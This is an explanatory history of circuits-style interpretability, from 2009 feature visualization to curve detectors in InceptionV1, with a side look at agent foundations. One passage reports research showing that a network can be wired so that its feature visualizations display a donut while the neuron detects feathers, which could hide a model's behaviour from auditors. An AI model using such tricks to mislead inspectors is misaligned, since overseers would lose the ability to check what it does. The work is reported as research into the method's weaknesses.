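# The roots of circuits-style interpretability in feature visualization and neuroscience

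## Basic terms, and how influence between fields can be judged

Circuits-style interpretability is a way of explaining an artificial neural network by studying its internal parts. Researchers find out what the parts of a trained network respond to, then study the numerical connections between them to see what they compute. The early circuits work tried to reverse engineer one image classifier. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes this work as the original project of mechanistic interpretability, the wider field that now takes a similar approach to large language models.

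The researchers who began circuits-style interpretability drew on other sciences to explain their work. In *Zoom In*, the introductory essay of the Circuits series in the online journal Distill, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed "an approach inspired by neuroscience or cellular biology", in which single neurons and even single weights deserve serious study. Meanwhile, another group of researchers, worried about the safety of future AI, was working on theories of goals and choice. Whether either tradition greatly influenced the circuits work depends partly on the historical record and partly on what one counts as influence.

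### Inside a network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another: the brightness of the pixels in a photograph, say, into a score for each of many possible labels. It does so in stages, and the unit of work at each stage is the neuron. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. In the vision networks that matter here, that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values by zero and leaves the rest alone. For three inputs the whole calculation fits on a line:

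y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant offset. Lecture notes from Duke University treat b as one more weight on an input that always equals 1.

Suppose the weights are −1, 1 and −1 and the offset is zero. Inputs of 0, 1, 0 give a sum of 1, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Inputs of 1, 1, 1 give −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, which the ReLU changes to 0. If the three inputs are neighboring pixels, the neuron responds to a bright dot between dark neighbors but not to a bright stripe. Someone who knew what the inputs stood for could have predicted both results from the weights, without running the network. Much of the circuits work is an attempt to do the same in networks with far more weights.

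The neuron's output is called its activation on that input. (In the Duke notes, the term refers to the sum before the ReLU, but interpretability researchers mostly use it for the value after.) Neurons at the same stage of the computation form a layer, and each layer takes the activations of an earlier one as its inputs. A training procedure sets the weights, rather than a person choosing them by hand. It adjusts them slightly over many examples until the outputs are roughly right, which is why the network's internal workings need explaining. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), notes that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result.

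Convolution means applying the same small set of weights at each position across an image. An example in MIT course slides applies the three weights above to a row of ten pixels, 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0. Sliding the weights along the row one pixel at a time gives the eight sums −1, 0, −1, 0, −2, 1, −1, 0. After the ReLU, the only nonzero value is the 1 at the position of the lone bright pixel, and the block of three bright pixels produces only zeros.

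Real images have two dimensions, so the weights form a square. InceptionV1, the 2014 image classifier that researchers studied in most of the early circuits work, uses some 5×5 convolutions, in which 25 weights connect an earlier neuron to a later one, one for each relative position. When the earlier neuron is active at a given position, it excites the later one if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. A "curve detector" in such a network is one set of weights that the network applies across the whole image.

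### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah suggests thinking of it as a neuron that detects something people can put into words, such as a car, an edge or a floppy ear. The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a feature more technically as a scalar function of the input (one number for each input) and, in a network, as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. The simplest direction is a single neuron. Researchers also need directions that combine neurons, because some neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

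The two definitions differ slightly, because any function of the input meets the technical one, including functions no person could describe. Olah and colleagues use a separate term, "meaningful feature", for features that respond to a describable property, and they make the empirical claim that a network's features are typically meaningful in this sense.

A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. When a feature is a direction that combines several neurons, its connection weights are calculated from the weights of those neurons. For example, suppose a direction is half neuron A plus half neuron B, and A and B connect to a later feature, neuron C, with weights 4 and −2. The direction's connection to C then has weight ½ × 4 + ½ × (−2) = 1. In InceptionV1, one circuit connects window detectors and wheel detectors to a car detector, with weights that make windows count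 at the top of the region and wheels at the bottom.

The circuits that Olah and colleagues study often contain fewer than a dozen features, but nothing in a network marks where a circuit ends, so the researcher decides which connections are small enough to leave out. Where to draw the boundary has not become much clearer with time. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, first thought that how to separate circuits was an implementation detail, but came to treat it as the main problem.

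Other methods of explanation only relate a network's inputs to its outputs. An attribution method scores each pixel of a photograph by how much it affected the output. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have changed the output. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish attribution, which addresses why a model made a particular decision, from mechanistic work, which addresses how it solved a general class of problems. A heat map highlighting a dog's snout partly explains why the network classified the photograph as it did, but it does not show whether the network has a snout detector, what feeds that detector, or whether the same parts handle a dog facing the other way.

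A clearer example in their review is a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person might do such sums by carrying, but the network had learned a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. Both methods give the same correct answers, so a list of inputs and outputs would not have shown which one the network used.

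Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, liken input–output explanation to behaviorism, the school of psychology that studied stimulus and response and left out mental states. The comparison is perhaps a little unfair to attribution, since some attribution methods use internal activations, as Davies and Khakzar acknowledge. They also call the two styles complementary. Circuits add a particular way to falsify an explanation, because an account of a circuit predicts what will change if the weights are edited, and an experimenter can make that edit. Olah and colleagues admit that statements about circuits cover much less ground than statements about a whole model's behavior.

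### Agent theory

Agent theory, or agent foundations, is mathematical and conceptual work on what goals, choice and optimization are. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, split it into decision theory, how to model a world larger than the modeler, how to pass goals on to a more intelligent successor, and the problems that arise when parts of an agent pursue their own goals. In a typical puzzle, which involves no trained network, an agent that reasons by proof about its own source code may choose five dollars over ten because it can prove that taking the ten would bring nothing. The proof holds only because the agent never takes the ten. Agent foundations is compared with circuits here because the two fields disagree about whether theory must come first. Circuits researchers began inspecting trained networks without exact definitions of "optimizer" and "goal". Soares and Fallenstein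 (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), granted that application has often preceded theory but held that, where mistakes can kill people, it is crucial that "certain theoretical insights come first". Their example was computer chess, which needed the idea of searching a tree of moves before anyone could justify trust in a practical shortcut. MIRI (2015) accordingly picked problems that might stay unsolved even with lots of computing power and very simple goals. The essay *Why Agent Foundations?* sets out the view that alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, can make no substantive progress until such questions have answers. It adds that exact definitions of "optimizer" and "goal" would let researchers inspect a trained system for an inner optimizer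 with the wrong goal.

### Four kinds of influence

An invented case helps separate the ways one field can affect another. Suppose railway engineers study how delays spread from train to train, and a historian suspects that their work derives from epidemiology.

- A method taken over: the engineers adopt contact tracing. For each late train they list every train it held up that day, then follow those trains in turn, using the steps in an epidemiologist's handbook.
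- A concept taken over: the engineers devise their own procedures, but they have picked up the idea of a superspreader and go looking for the few stations that cause most of the trouble. Otherwise they would have averaged over all stations.
- People or criticism that crossed between fields: an epidemiologist reads a draft and objects that busy stations report delays more faithfully than quiet ones. The engineers redo their counts.
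- A likeness noticed only afterwards: the engineers derive an equation for delays from timetable data. Years later a reader points out that it has the form of a standard equation for epidemics, which none of them had seen.

A borrowed method or concept, or an outside critic, tends to leave evidence a historian can check, such as a citation, an acknowledgment or a revised draft. The historian can also ask what the engineers would have done without epidemiology. In the case of the equation, they would have done the same thing, because they knew nothing about epidemiology.

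Such a likeness can arise because both fields face problems with the same structure, or because both drew on a third source. It can also come from the search itself, since anyone who compares a finished piece of work with a dozen sciences will probably find a match somewhere, and is unlikely to mention the sciences that didn't match. Such a likeness is therefore the weakest evidence of influence. It may still be useful, and if the engineers read the letter and then copy a vaccination strategy, there is real influence from then on.

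Similarities between circuits research and neuroscience may come from a third source rather than from direct influence. Artificial neurons began as loose models of biological neurons, so some resemblance between the two fields existed before anyone looked inside a network.

Real cases are harder to judge than the railway examples. Davies and Khakzar drew their parallel with behaviorism in 2024, when the methods they were discussing already existed, so it is little evidence of where those methods came from. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) is a better candidate for borrowing a concept, because the researchers state that a neuroscientific theory of conscious access inspired their experiments. Sharkey and colleagues write that early studies of single artificial neurons "paid homage to the 'Neuron Doctrine'", the view that the individual biological neuron is the structural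 and functional unit of the nervous system. They made that judgment in 2025 about papers dating back to 2009, and only those papers can confirm it. Even a stated inspiration deserves some suspicion, since researchers like to link their work to respected predecessors, and an analogy in an introduction may have had no effect on the experiments.

### Main steps, 2009 to 2026

- 2009: Erhan, Bengio, Courville and Vincent compute images that strongly activate chosen neurons.
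- 2014: Szegedy and colleagues publish InceptionV1.
- 2015: Alexander Mordvintsev's DeepDream images stir wide interest in what vision networks contain.
- 2017: Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert refine the making of such images in *Feature Visualization*.
- 2018: Olah begins trying to explain neurons through their weights.
- March 2020: *Zoom In* sets out the circuits program.
- 2021: Researchers at the AI company Anthropic extend the approach to transformers.
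- 2022: Elhage and colleagues study superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons, in toy networks.
- 2023: Anthropic researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few learned items, on a small language model.
- 2024: *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* brings sparse autoencoders back to the network where the circuits work began.
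- 2025: Anthropic publishes *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which, in the summary by *J-Space* (2026), traced multi-step reasoning and the planning of poetry in Claude 3.5 Haiku.
- July 2026: Anthropic reports a small set of internal patterns in its Claude models that works like a shared workspace.
- October 2026: Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1.
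- November 2026: Curt Tigges and coauthors publish a companion paper, and inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, answers with measurements on 23 open models.

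## 2009 to 2019: images that show what a neuron in a vision network detects

To study how neurons connect, a researcher first needs some idea of what each one responds to. In the first layer of a vision network, the weights apply directly to pixels, so displaying them as a small picture shows what a neuron responds to. A deeper neuron takes its inputs from other neurons, so its weights don't form a picture. Researchers can instead make an image that strongly activates the neuron, a method called feature visualization. It began in 2009 as an experiment on tiny grayscale image patches, and by 2019 it was the usual way of looking at neurons in InceptionV1.

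### The algorithm

In training, the images stay fixed and the weights change. Feature visualization does the reverse.

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run the network on the image and read off the chosen neuron's activation.
3. Compute the gradient of that activation with respect to the pixels. The gradient is a list with one number per pixel, which gives how fast the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter.
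4. Change every pixel by a small amount, in proportion to its number in the list.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the activation hardly rises any more.

The three-pixel neuron from the previous section has weights −1, 1 and −1. If the noise is 0.2, 0.5, 0.1, the activation is 0.2. The gradient is the list of weights, so a step of size 0.1 changes the pixels to 0.1, 0.6, 0.0 and the activation to 0.5. Further steps keep darkening the outer pixels and brightening the middle one forever, so the method needs some limit on the image.

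Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method as "activation maximization". They fixed the image's length, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values:

x* = arg max a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here a(x) is the neuron's activation on image x, ρ is the fixed length, and "arg max" means the image that produces the highest activation. For the three-pixel neuron, that image is proportional to the weights, so its pixels are dark, bright and dark. For a deeper neuron, the algorithm may reach only a local peak, where every small change lowers the activation but some quite different image would raise it.

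Later researchers mostly used a penalty instead of a fixed length:

x* = arg max [a(x) − λR(x)]

The regularizer R(x) is large for the kinds of image the researcher wants to avoid, and λ sets its weight. The simplest choice is R(x) = ‖x‖².

That choice limits the overall size of the pixel values but not their arrangement. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph leaves ‖x‖² unchanged. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) report in *Feature Visualization* that when nothing else constrains the image, the result is mostly high-frequency noise, in which values jump between neighboring pixels, yet the neuron responds strongly to it. They do not fully understand why this noise forms, but they trace an important part of it to layers that skip or discard positions. If a filter three pixels wide moves along a row two pixels at a time, every second pixel falls under two positions of the filter and the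 rest fall under only one. The gradient therefore tends to be larger at alternate pixels, and over many steps a checkerboard builds up. Max pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small region, has a similar effect because the gradient reaches only the position that held that value. The noise also seems closely related to adversarial examples, images with small, deliberate changes that make a network misclassify them.

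### From gray patches to DeepDream, 2009 to 2015

Erhan and his coauthors tried the method on two types of network trained without labels, using 28×28-pixel handwritten digits and 12×12-pixel patches of natural images. They ran it from nine random starts for each neuron, and most runs ended at roughly the same pattern. This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer neuron could easily have had many separate peaks. Some neurons responded to corners, and others to shapes resembling digits. The patterns mostly activated only the neurons they were made for. On 20×20-pixel patches, however, the runs ended at different patterns, and Erhan and his coauthors suspected that the method had worked only because their images were so simple.

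Neuroscience plays a small part in this paper. The natural image patches came from a 1996 study by Olshausen and Field of how cells in the visual cortex could come to respond as they do, and the conclusion compares studying single units with neuroscientists' study of single biological neurons. But the paper presents the method as a solution to a practical problem. Researchers who collect the training images that most activate a neuron still have to decide how many to keep, what the images have in common and which part of each one matters. Searching over all possible images for one that strongly activates the neuron avoids those decisions.

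Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, objected that activation maximization needs a careful starting point and gives no information about a neuron's invariances, the changes to an input that don't affect its response. Their "deconvnet" instead starts from one activation on a real photograph, sets all others in that layer to zero, and runs the network's operations backwards to the pixels. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each region, so the deconvnet uses a record of where that value came from to put it back in place. The output resembles a fragment of the photograph in which the parts that contributed most to the activation stand out.

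Zeiler and Fergus projected each neuron's nine strongest activations back to pixels to see what varied and what stayed the same among the patterns that activated it. One neuron's nine image patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that it was responding to the grass in the background. They checked the projections by sliding a gray square over a photograph, and the neuron's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the structure that the projection had shown. They also used the projections to find faults in the first two layers of a leading classifier, and the redesigned network, with smaller filters and smaller steps between them, was more accurate.

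Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied optimization to a large image classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Because the network had learned from labels, they knew which output neuron stood for which class. They maximized a class's score minus λ‖x‖². They used the raw score instead of the final probability because probabilities must sum to one, so the probability of "lemon" can rise just because the scores of other classes fall, even if the image looks no more like a lemon. They also proved that a deconvnet is almost the same calculation as the gradient. The two differ only at the ReLU, where the gradient passes through neurons that were active in the forward pass, while the deconvnet passes whatever is positive in the backward signal.

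By 2015 researchers were mainly working on better regularizers. Yosinski, Clune and coauthors combined several new ones in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) and got clearer images. In June of that year, *Inceptionism*, by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka at Google, described requiring the image to share some statistics of natural images, such as correlation between neighboring pixels. In their best-known example, every image generated for the class "dumbbell" included a muscular arm. They guessed that the training images had perhaps never shown a dumbbell without one.

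The same post described what became known as DeepDream, which starts from a photograph and maximizes the sum of the squared activations of a whole layer. The slope of a² is 2a, so a neuron with activation 3 has three times as much influence on how the image changes as one with activation 1, other things being equal. Each step strengthens whatever the layer already faintly detects, so a cloud that slightly resembles a bird becomes a detailed bird. DeepDream reveals little about any particular neuron and had more effect on people. The code was released two weeks later and "grew into a small art movement", as Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) write in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. They describe their later work on single neurons as a continuation of the same research.

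### Regularizers and diversity

By 2017, researchers had published about ten methods for making images that show what a neuron detects. *Feature Visualization* arranged them by how strongly they constrain the image, from unconstrained optimization to real photographs.

| Constraint | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Follows the gradient alone | Noise dominates |
| Frequency penalty | Penalizes differences between neighboring pixels, or blurs the image at each step | Less noise, but weaker edges too |
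| Transformation robustness | Shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step | Less noise, especially alongside a frequency penalty |
| Learned prior | Keeps the image close to what a separate model of real images allows | The most realistic images, but of uncertain origin |
| Dataset examples | Picks existing photographs | Fully realistic, but full of things that merely accompany the cause |

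Small shifts work because moving a checkerboard by one pixel inverts it, so it is unlikely to activate the neuron in the same way, while a dog's snout remains recognizable after the same shift. The article's recipe used 2,560 steps. At each step, it shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

The article's largest technical contribution was a change of coordinates. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert adjusted the strengths of the coarse and fine waves that add up to an image, rather than adjusting its pixels directly. They scaled the waves so that all frequencies had equal energy, and separated the colors in a similar way. This doesn't move the peaks, but it changes which direction counts as steepest, and so which peak the algorithm reaches. The images looked much better and developed faster. They could not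 tell for sure whether the change only speeds up the climb or also acts as a hidden regularizer.

They also addressed the complaint about invariances. A single optimized image shows one way to activate a neuron, and there may be others. So they optimized several images together and penalized them for resembling each other:

maximize a(x₁) + … + a(xₙ) − μ × (sum of similarities between pairs)

The measure of similarity between images compares which detectors in a layer tend to be active together, and comes from work on imitating artistic styles. For one neuron, the single image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Some of the varied images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the neuron was probably responding to the texture of fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like texture and color. Varied images also showed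 the mix of things that the cat-and-car neuron detects. But pushing the images to differ can add details unrelated to the neuron, such as stray eyes.

### Labels, interfaces and atlases

Bau, Zhou and coauthors took a different approach the same year in *Network Dissection* (2017). They assembled 63,305 images with a label for every pixel (as described in *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models*, 2019) and ran them through a trained network. They scored each neuron against each labelled concept by how well the regions that activated the neuron overlapped the regions with that label. A neuron scores well as a wheel detector if it is active mostly on pixels labelled "wheel", and on most of those pixels.

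The score lets researchers compare thousands of neurons without having to interpret strange pictures, but it can only find concepts on its list. Bau and coauthors found that single neurons matched a concept more often than random directions did. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had a similar experience with optimized images, although random directions often seemed meaningful too. These findings modestly supported treating the single neuron as a sensible unit of study, as the circuits work later did.

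Feature visualization shows what a neuron detects but not how the network uses that neuron, so *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) combined the pictures with attribution, which estimates each neuron's effect on the output. For a photograph of a Labrador, the paper's interface replaced each neuron's index number with its feature visualization, such as a picture of a floppy ear. It then estimated the neuron's effect by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. If a floppy-ear neuron has activation 4, and each extra unit would add 0.5 to the "Labrador" score, its estimated contribution is 2.

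Such an estimate treats the network as if it were linear, and the article acknowledged that attribution methods had proved unreliable. It made an exception for adjacent layers, where the relation is nearly linear and the estimate is more reliable. Circuits researchers soon studied curve detectors by reading the weights between adjacent layers directly, a method that, unlike the estimate, does not depend on a particular photograph.

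The article's acknowledgments thank Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others for conversations about how interpretability relates to safety. These conversations link the article to people concerned with the safety of future AI, which bears on why the work seemed worth doing. Its techniques come from optimization, attribution, matrix factorization and interface design, and they show no sign of drawing on a theory of agency.

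Looking at neurons one at a time still gives no overview. For *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues ran a million photographs through InceptionV1. At one random position in each photograph, they recorded the activations of all the neurons in a layer as a list of numbers. An algorithm then placed the lists on a flat map, with similar lists close together. They laid a grid over the map, averaged the lists in each cell and made an image for each average. Across the map of a middle layer, images of animal heads gradually give way to fur, then to legs and the ground under them, then to beaches and water.

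The atlas also led to predictions about the network's behavior. In the part of the map that separated gray whales from great white sharks, one cell looked like both a shark's mouth and the red stitching on a baseball. Pasting a small baseball onto a photograph of a gray whale changed the classification to "great white shark". Carter and coauthors tried such patches on 1,000 photographs for each of several pairs of classes. The patches produced the intended mistake in about 40% of photographs, or about half when the best corner and size were used for each one. They also tested random noise to check that covering part of the photograph was not enough to cause the mistake. Purpose-built adversarial patches work far more reliably, but a person devised these by looking at the atlas's pictures. That makes them some of the best evidence from the decade that such pictures carry real information.

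The atlas is also limited because it shows only combinations of activations that occur in the chosen photographs, flattens hundreds of dimensions into two, and has a layout that depends on settings the researcher picks.

### The causal argument

A photograph that activates a neuron also contains much that doesn't affect the neuron. If every dumbbell in the training set comes with an arm, the photographs alone don't show whether the neuron responds to the weight, the arm or both. Optimization starts from noise, which contains neither a weight nor an arm. Olah and colleagues argued in 2020 that InceptionV1 has curve detectors. Their first reason was that the optimized images contain curves, and everything in those images "was added to cause the neuron to fire more".

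That is strictly true only of an unregularized image, which is mostly noise. A regularized image maximizes a(x) − λR(x), so some of its content may be there because it lowers R. A smooth background, for example, may reflect the penalty on differences between pixels rather than the neuron. A learned prior makes the problem much worse. A generator trained on thousands of dog images can produce a whole dog even if the neuron responds only to the snout. Olah, Satyanarayan and coauthors avoided learned priors for this reason.

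The argument mostly holds for weaker regularizers. A preference for smoothness, or for patterns that survive a small shift, does not particularly favor whiskers or wheels, so if whiskers appear, the neuron's gradient is the likely explanation. But this shows only that whiskers raise the neuron's activation in this image. The neuron may not respond to them in photographs, where its activations are usually much lower, and it may also respond to other things. Several researchers tested the method on photographs.

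### Tests of the method

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people to predict activations in InceptionV1. In each trial, a participant saw some reference images that strongly activated a feature map (one detector applied across the image) and some that weakly activated it, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The reference images were either photographs or optimized images made by the 2017 method.

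With optimized images, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time (chance was 50%). With photographs, they chose correctly 92% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster on average. In a second experiment with 23 participants, accuracy was 72% with optimized images and 91% with photographs. When participants had only a single reference image, the gap narrowed, with accuracy of roughly 65% for optimized images and 73% for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Detectors that had looked especially clear in the 2017 article were not significantly easier than random ones, which partly answers the concern that published examples were picked for their clarity.

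Optimized images help people predict a neuron's activations, but photographs help more. This result is awkward for advocates of optimized images, who had called them a powerful way to find out what a network really detects. However, the task favors photographs because the test images are also photographs. If dumbbells always appear with arms, a participant who wrongly believes that a dumbbell detector responds to arms will still pick the right photograph. The experiment measures how well people predict activations on typical photographs, whereas the causal argument for optimized images was about distinguishing what activates a neuron from what usually appears with it. Borowski and colleagues reply that users mainly want explanations of behavior on natural images. They also note that they chose test photographs with extreme activations, so performance on ordinary ones would probably be lower.

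Roland Zimmermann continued this line of work with experiments in 2021 and 2024. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) cites them among the evidence that people often struggle to make sense of the images. The paper also challenges the method in a different way, by building networks in which the images misrepresent what neurons detect.

Suppose D is the activation of a donut neuron and F that of a feather neuron. They trained a small classifier whose output E is 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from any stage of feature visualization. They then wired up a new neuron A, which in effect computes

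A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number. On a photograph E is 1, so the first term vanishes and A equals F. During feature visualization E is 0, the second term vanishes and A equals D. The neuron responds to feathers in every photograph, and its feature visualization shows a donut. When they did this to the whole last layer of InceptionV1, accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A variant made the neurons display the Mona Lisa. A second trick needed no classifier, because optimized images produce much larger activations than photographs do. Extra units that stay silent below a high threshold made all 512 neurons in one layer of another network give nearly the same picture, with no change in accuracy.

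No one expects training to produce such a circuit by accident. The result matters mainly for audits, since a company could hide what its model does from an inspector who relied on these images.

Geirhos and colleagues used a separate test for ordinary networks. If an optimized image for "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in each layer as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity in an unmodified InceptionV1, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The optimized images scored around 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

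This is the most damaging result for the method, but Geirhos and coauthors tested only images of output neurons, which are the furthest from the pixels, while the circuits work relies mostly on images of neurons in earlier layers. An optimized image may also have odd colors and textures that change activity in the early layers without affecting what the neuron detects. Geirhos and coauthors accept such differences in low-level features, but they expected the middle layers, which detect parts of objects, to agree better than they did.

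They also proved that knowing exactly which images give a neuron's highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, does not guarantee better predictions of its response to other images than guessing the midpoint. For any neural network, there is another with the same two extremes that behaves very differently in between. The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, and a similar argument would apply to any finite collection of examples, including photographs. It is a good reason not to treat an image as proof of what a neuron detects, but it does not show that the images usually mislead.

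They recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them, and always looking at photographs as well. The circuits researchers had largely worked this way already. The 2017 article stated that feature visualization would never give a complete understanding by itself, and the method supplied one of the seven arguments about the curve detectors.

### Use since 2024

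Vision researchers continued to use the method after these criticisms. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) observed that nearly every interpretability tool still depended on images that strongly excite a feature. They pointed out that an image of a banana does not explain why a banana detector fails to respond to a duck's bill. The most inhibiting image is little help, since the ReLU discards negative values. They therefore looked for photographs that excite and inhibit a feature at once, and used a newer version of feature visualization to show the two influences separately.

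By 2025 and 2026, most circuits research concerned language models, where feature visualization is hard to apply. The method works by adjusting an image's pixels in small steps, but words are discrete and can't be adjusted gradually. Researchers now use it mainly on vision networks, and more to suggest hypotheses than to prove them. Much of what they believe about the neurons of InceptionV1 began with these images.

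## 2018 to 2021: reading algorithms from the weights of a vision network

A feature visualization can suggest that a neuron detects curves, but it doesn't show how the network detects them. That explanation has to come from the weights, and before 2018 researchers rarely looked at weights beyond the first layer. A weight in a deeper layer is hard to interpret without knowing what the two neurons it connects detect.

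In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Chris Olah compared a neural network to a computer program whose variables have lost their meanings. Reverse engineering the network requires understanding its neurons and then the weights between them. Olah's team used feature visualizations as the variable names. In a 2021 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he likened the weights to the program's instructions. This view draws more on programming than on biology. Neuroscientists can't read every connection strength in a brain, but anyone with a copy of InceptionV1 can read or change every weight.

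Olah made the first attempts to read algorithms from a vision network's weights in 2018. By the middle of that year, he had noticed that several neurons in InceptionV1 detected the same curve in different orientations. According to the credits in *Zoom In*, Gabriel Goh then found the first recurring pattern in the weights, in which negative weights make a neuron more specialized. Nick Cammarata traced larger and deeper circuits and studied the curve detectors in detail. Ludwig Schubert analyzed a less expected family of neurons, the high-low frequency detectors. They published the results in Distill as the Circuits thread, a series of short articles that ran from March 2020 to April 2021. *Mechanistic?* (2024), which traces the history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", credits Olah with coining it and finds its first public use in the thread.

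### Three claims

*Zoom In* opened the thread with three claims. Olah and colleagues called them speculative and deliberately stated them in a strong form, as an early cell biologist had done with his own claims.

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can rigorously study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also rigorously study and understand.
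3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. This is the universality claim.

"Zoom In" supported its claims about features and circuits with detailed case studies from one network. For universality, it stated that "the only evidence we can offer today is anecdotal". Circuits research could continue without universality, but researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. If universality held in its strongest form, they could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it on every new vision model.

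### How curve detectors respond to images

The team chose curve detectors as its main test case because they fell between first-layer edge detectors, which most researchers accepted, and apparent ear or face detectors, which some thought were really responding to something else. Curves are also easy to draw by computer, and the neurons that detect them are only a few layers deep, so a researcher can trace every connection back to the pixels.

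In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues studied ten neurons in a layer called mixed3b. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels in one preferred orientation, and responds less as the curve rotates away from that orientation. The network learned these detectors even though it was trained only to label photographs correctly.

*Zoom In* gives seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four rely on the neurons' responses to images, and three of those four use classic methods of visual neuroscience.

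The argument from feature visualization holds up when the procedure rewards variety, since every optimized image still contains curves.

The second argument uses photographs, and the team tested it most thoroughly on one neuron. Without seeing the neuron's activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves in roughly the right orientation, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees off, and images without a curve. These groups separated cleanly by activation, and the strongest activations reliably came from curves. But strong activations are very rare. The neuron is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the images that activated it weakly had no curve that Cammarata could see.

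One way to weigh an activation level is by how much it contributes to the neuron's average output. This is a × p(a), where p(a) is the share of cases in which the activation is a. An activation of 10 in 1% of cases counts as much as an activation of 1 in 10% of cases. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the neuron's output. The article attributes the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that cause the neuron to misfire. As evidence, it includes pictures of what the earlier neurons were contributing, which show faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as having none. This check isn't fully independent, because some of those earlier neurons are curve detectors themselves, so pictures of their contributions would tend to contain curves anyway.

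The third argument comes from synthetic images. The team drew curves of every orientation and many radii, and some of these drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the color or brightness made little difference. Sharp corners had a weaker effect, which grew as the corners became rounder. One weakness was that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations.

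For the joint tuning argument, the team rotated photographs that activated one neuron. As its activation fell, the neuron with the next orientation became active, which suggests that all ten detect rotated versions of one shape. *Zoom In* states that together they cover the full 360 degrees. This slightly overstates their coverage, because the plots in *Curve Detectors* have two large gaps and some smaller ones. Neurons that respond to curves in two orientations partly fill these gaps. In 2024, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found more curve detectors in the gaps by looking for directions that combine several neurons. The family is therefore more complete than it appears from single neurons, which fits the original claim that features are directions.

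### How the weights detect a curve

The remaining three arguments use the circuit. One is that a researcher can read a method of detecting curves from the weights.

The layer before mixed3b contains simpler curve detectors. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each of them to each curve detector in mixed3b. When the two neurons respond most strongly to the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, with small negative weights or zeros around it. The early neuron therefore excites the later one wherever it detects a piece of curve tangent to the larger curve. When the two respond most strongly to opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative.

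A simplified example shows why positive and negative weights are both useful. Suppose a later neuron detects a long arch, and five positions along the arch matter. At each position, an early arch detector has weight 1 and an early detector of the opposite curve, a cup, has weight −1. A long arch activates the arch detector at all five positions, giving a sum of 5. A wavy line that bends like an arch at three positions and like a cup at two gives 3 − 2 = 1, but would give 3 without the negative weights.

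The inhibition may also explain why the curve detectors in mixed3b lack the echoes that the earlier ones have. Echoes are the team's term for weak responses to curves turned by 180 degrees.

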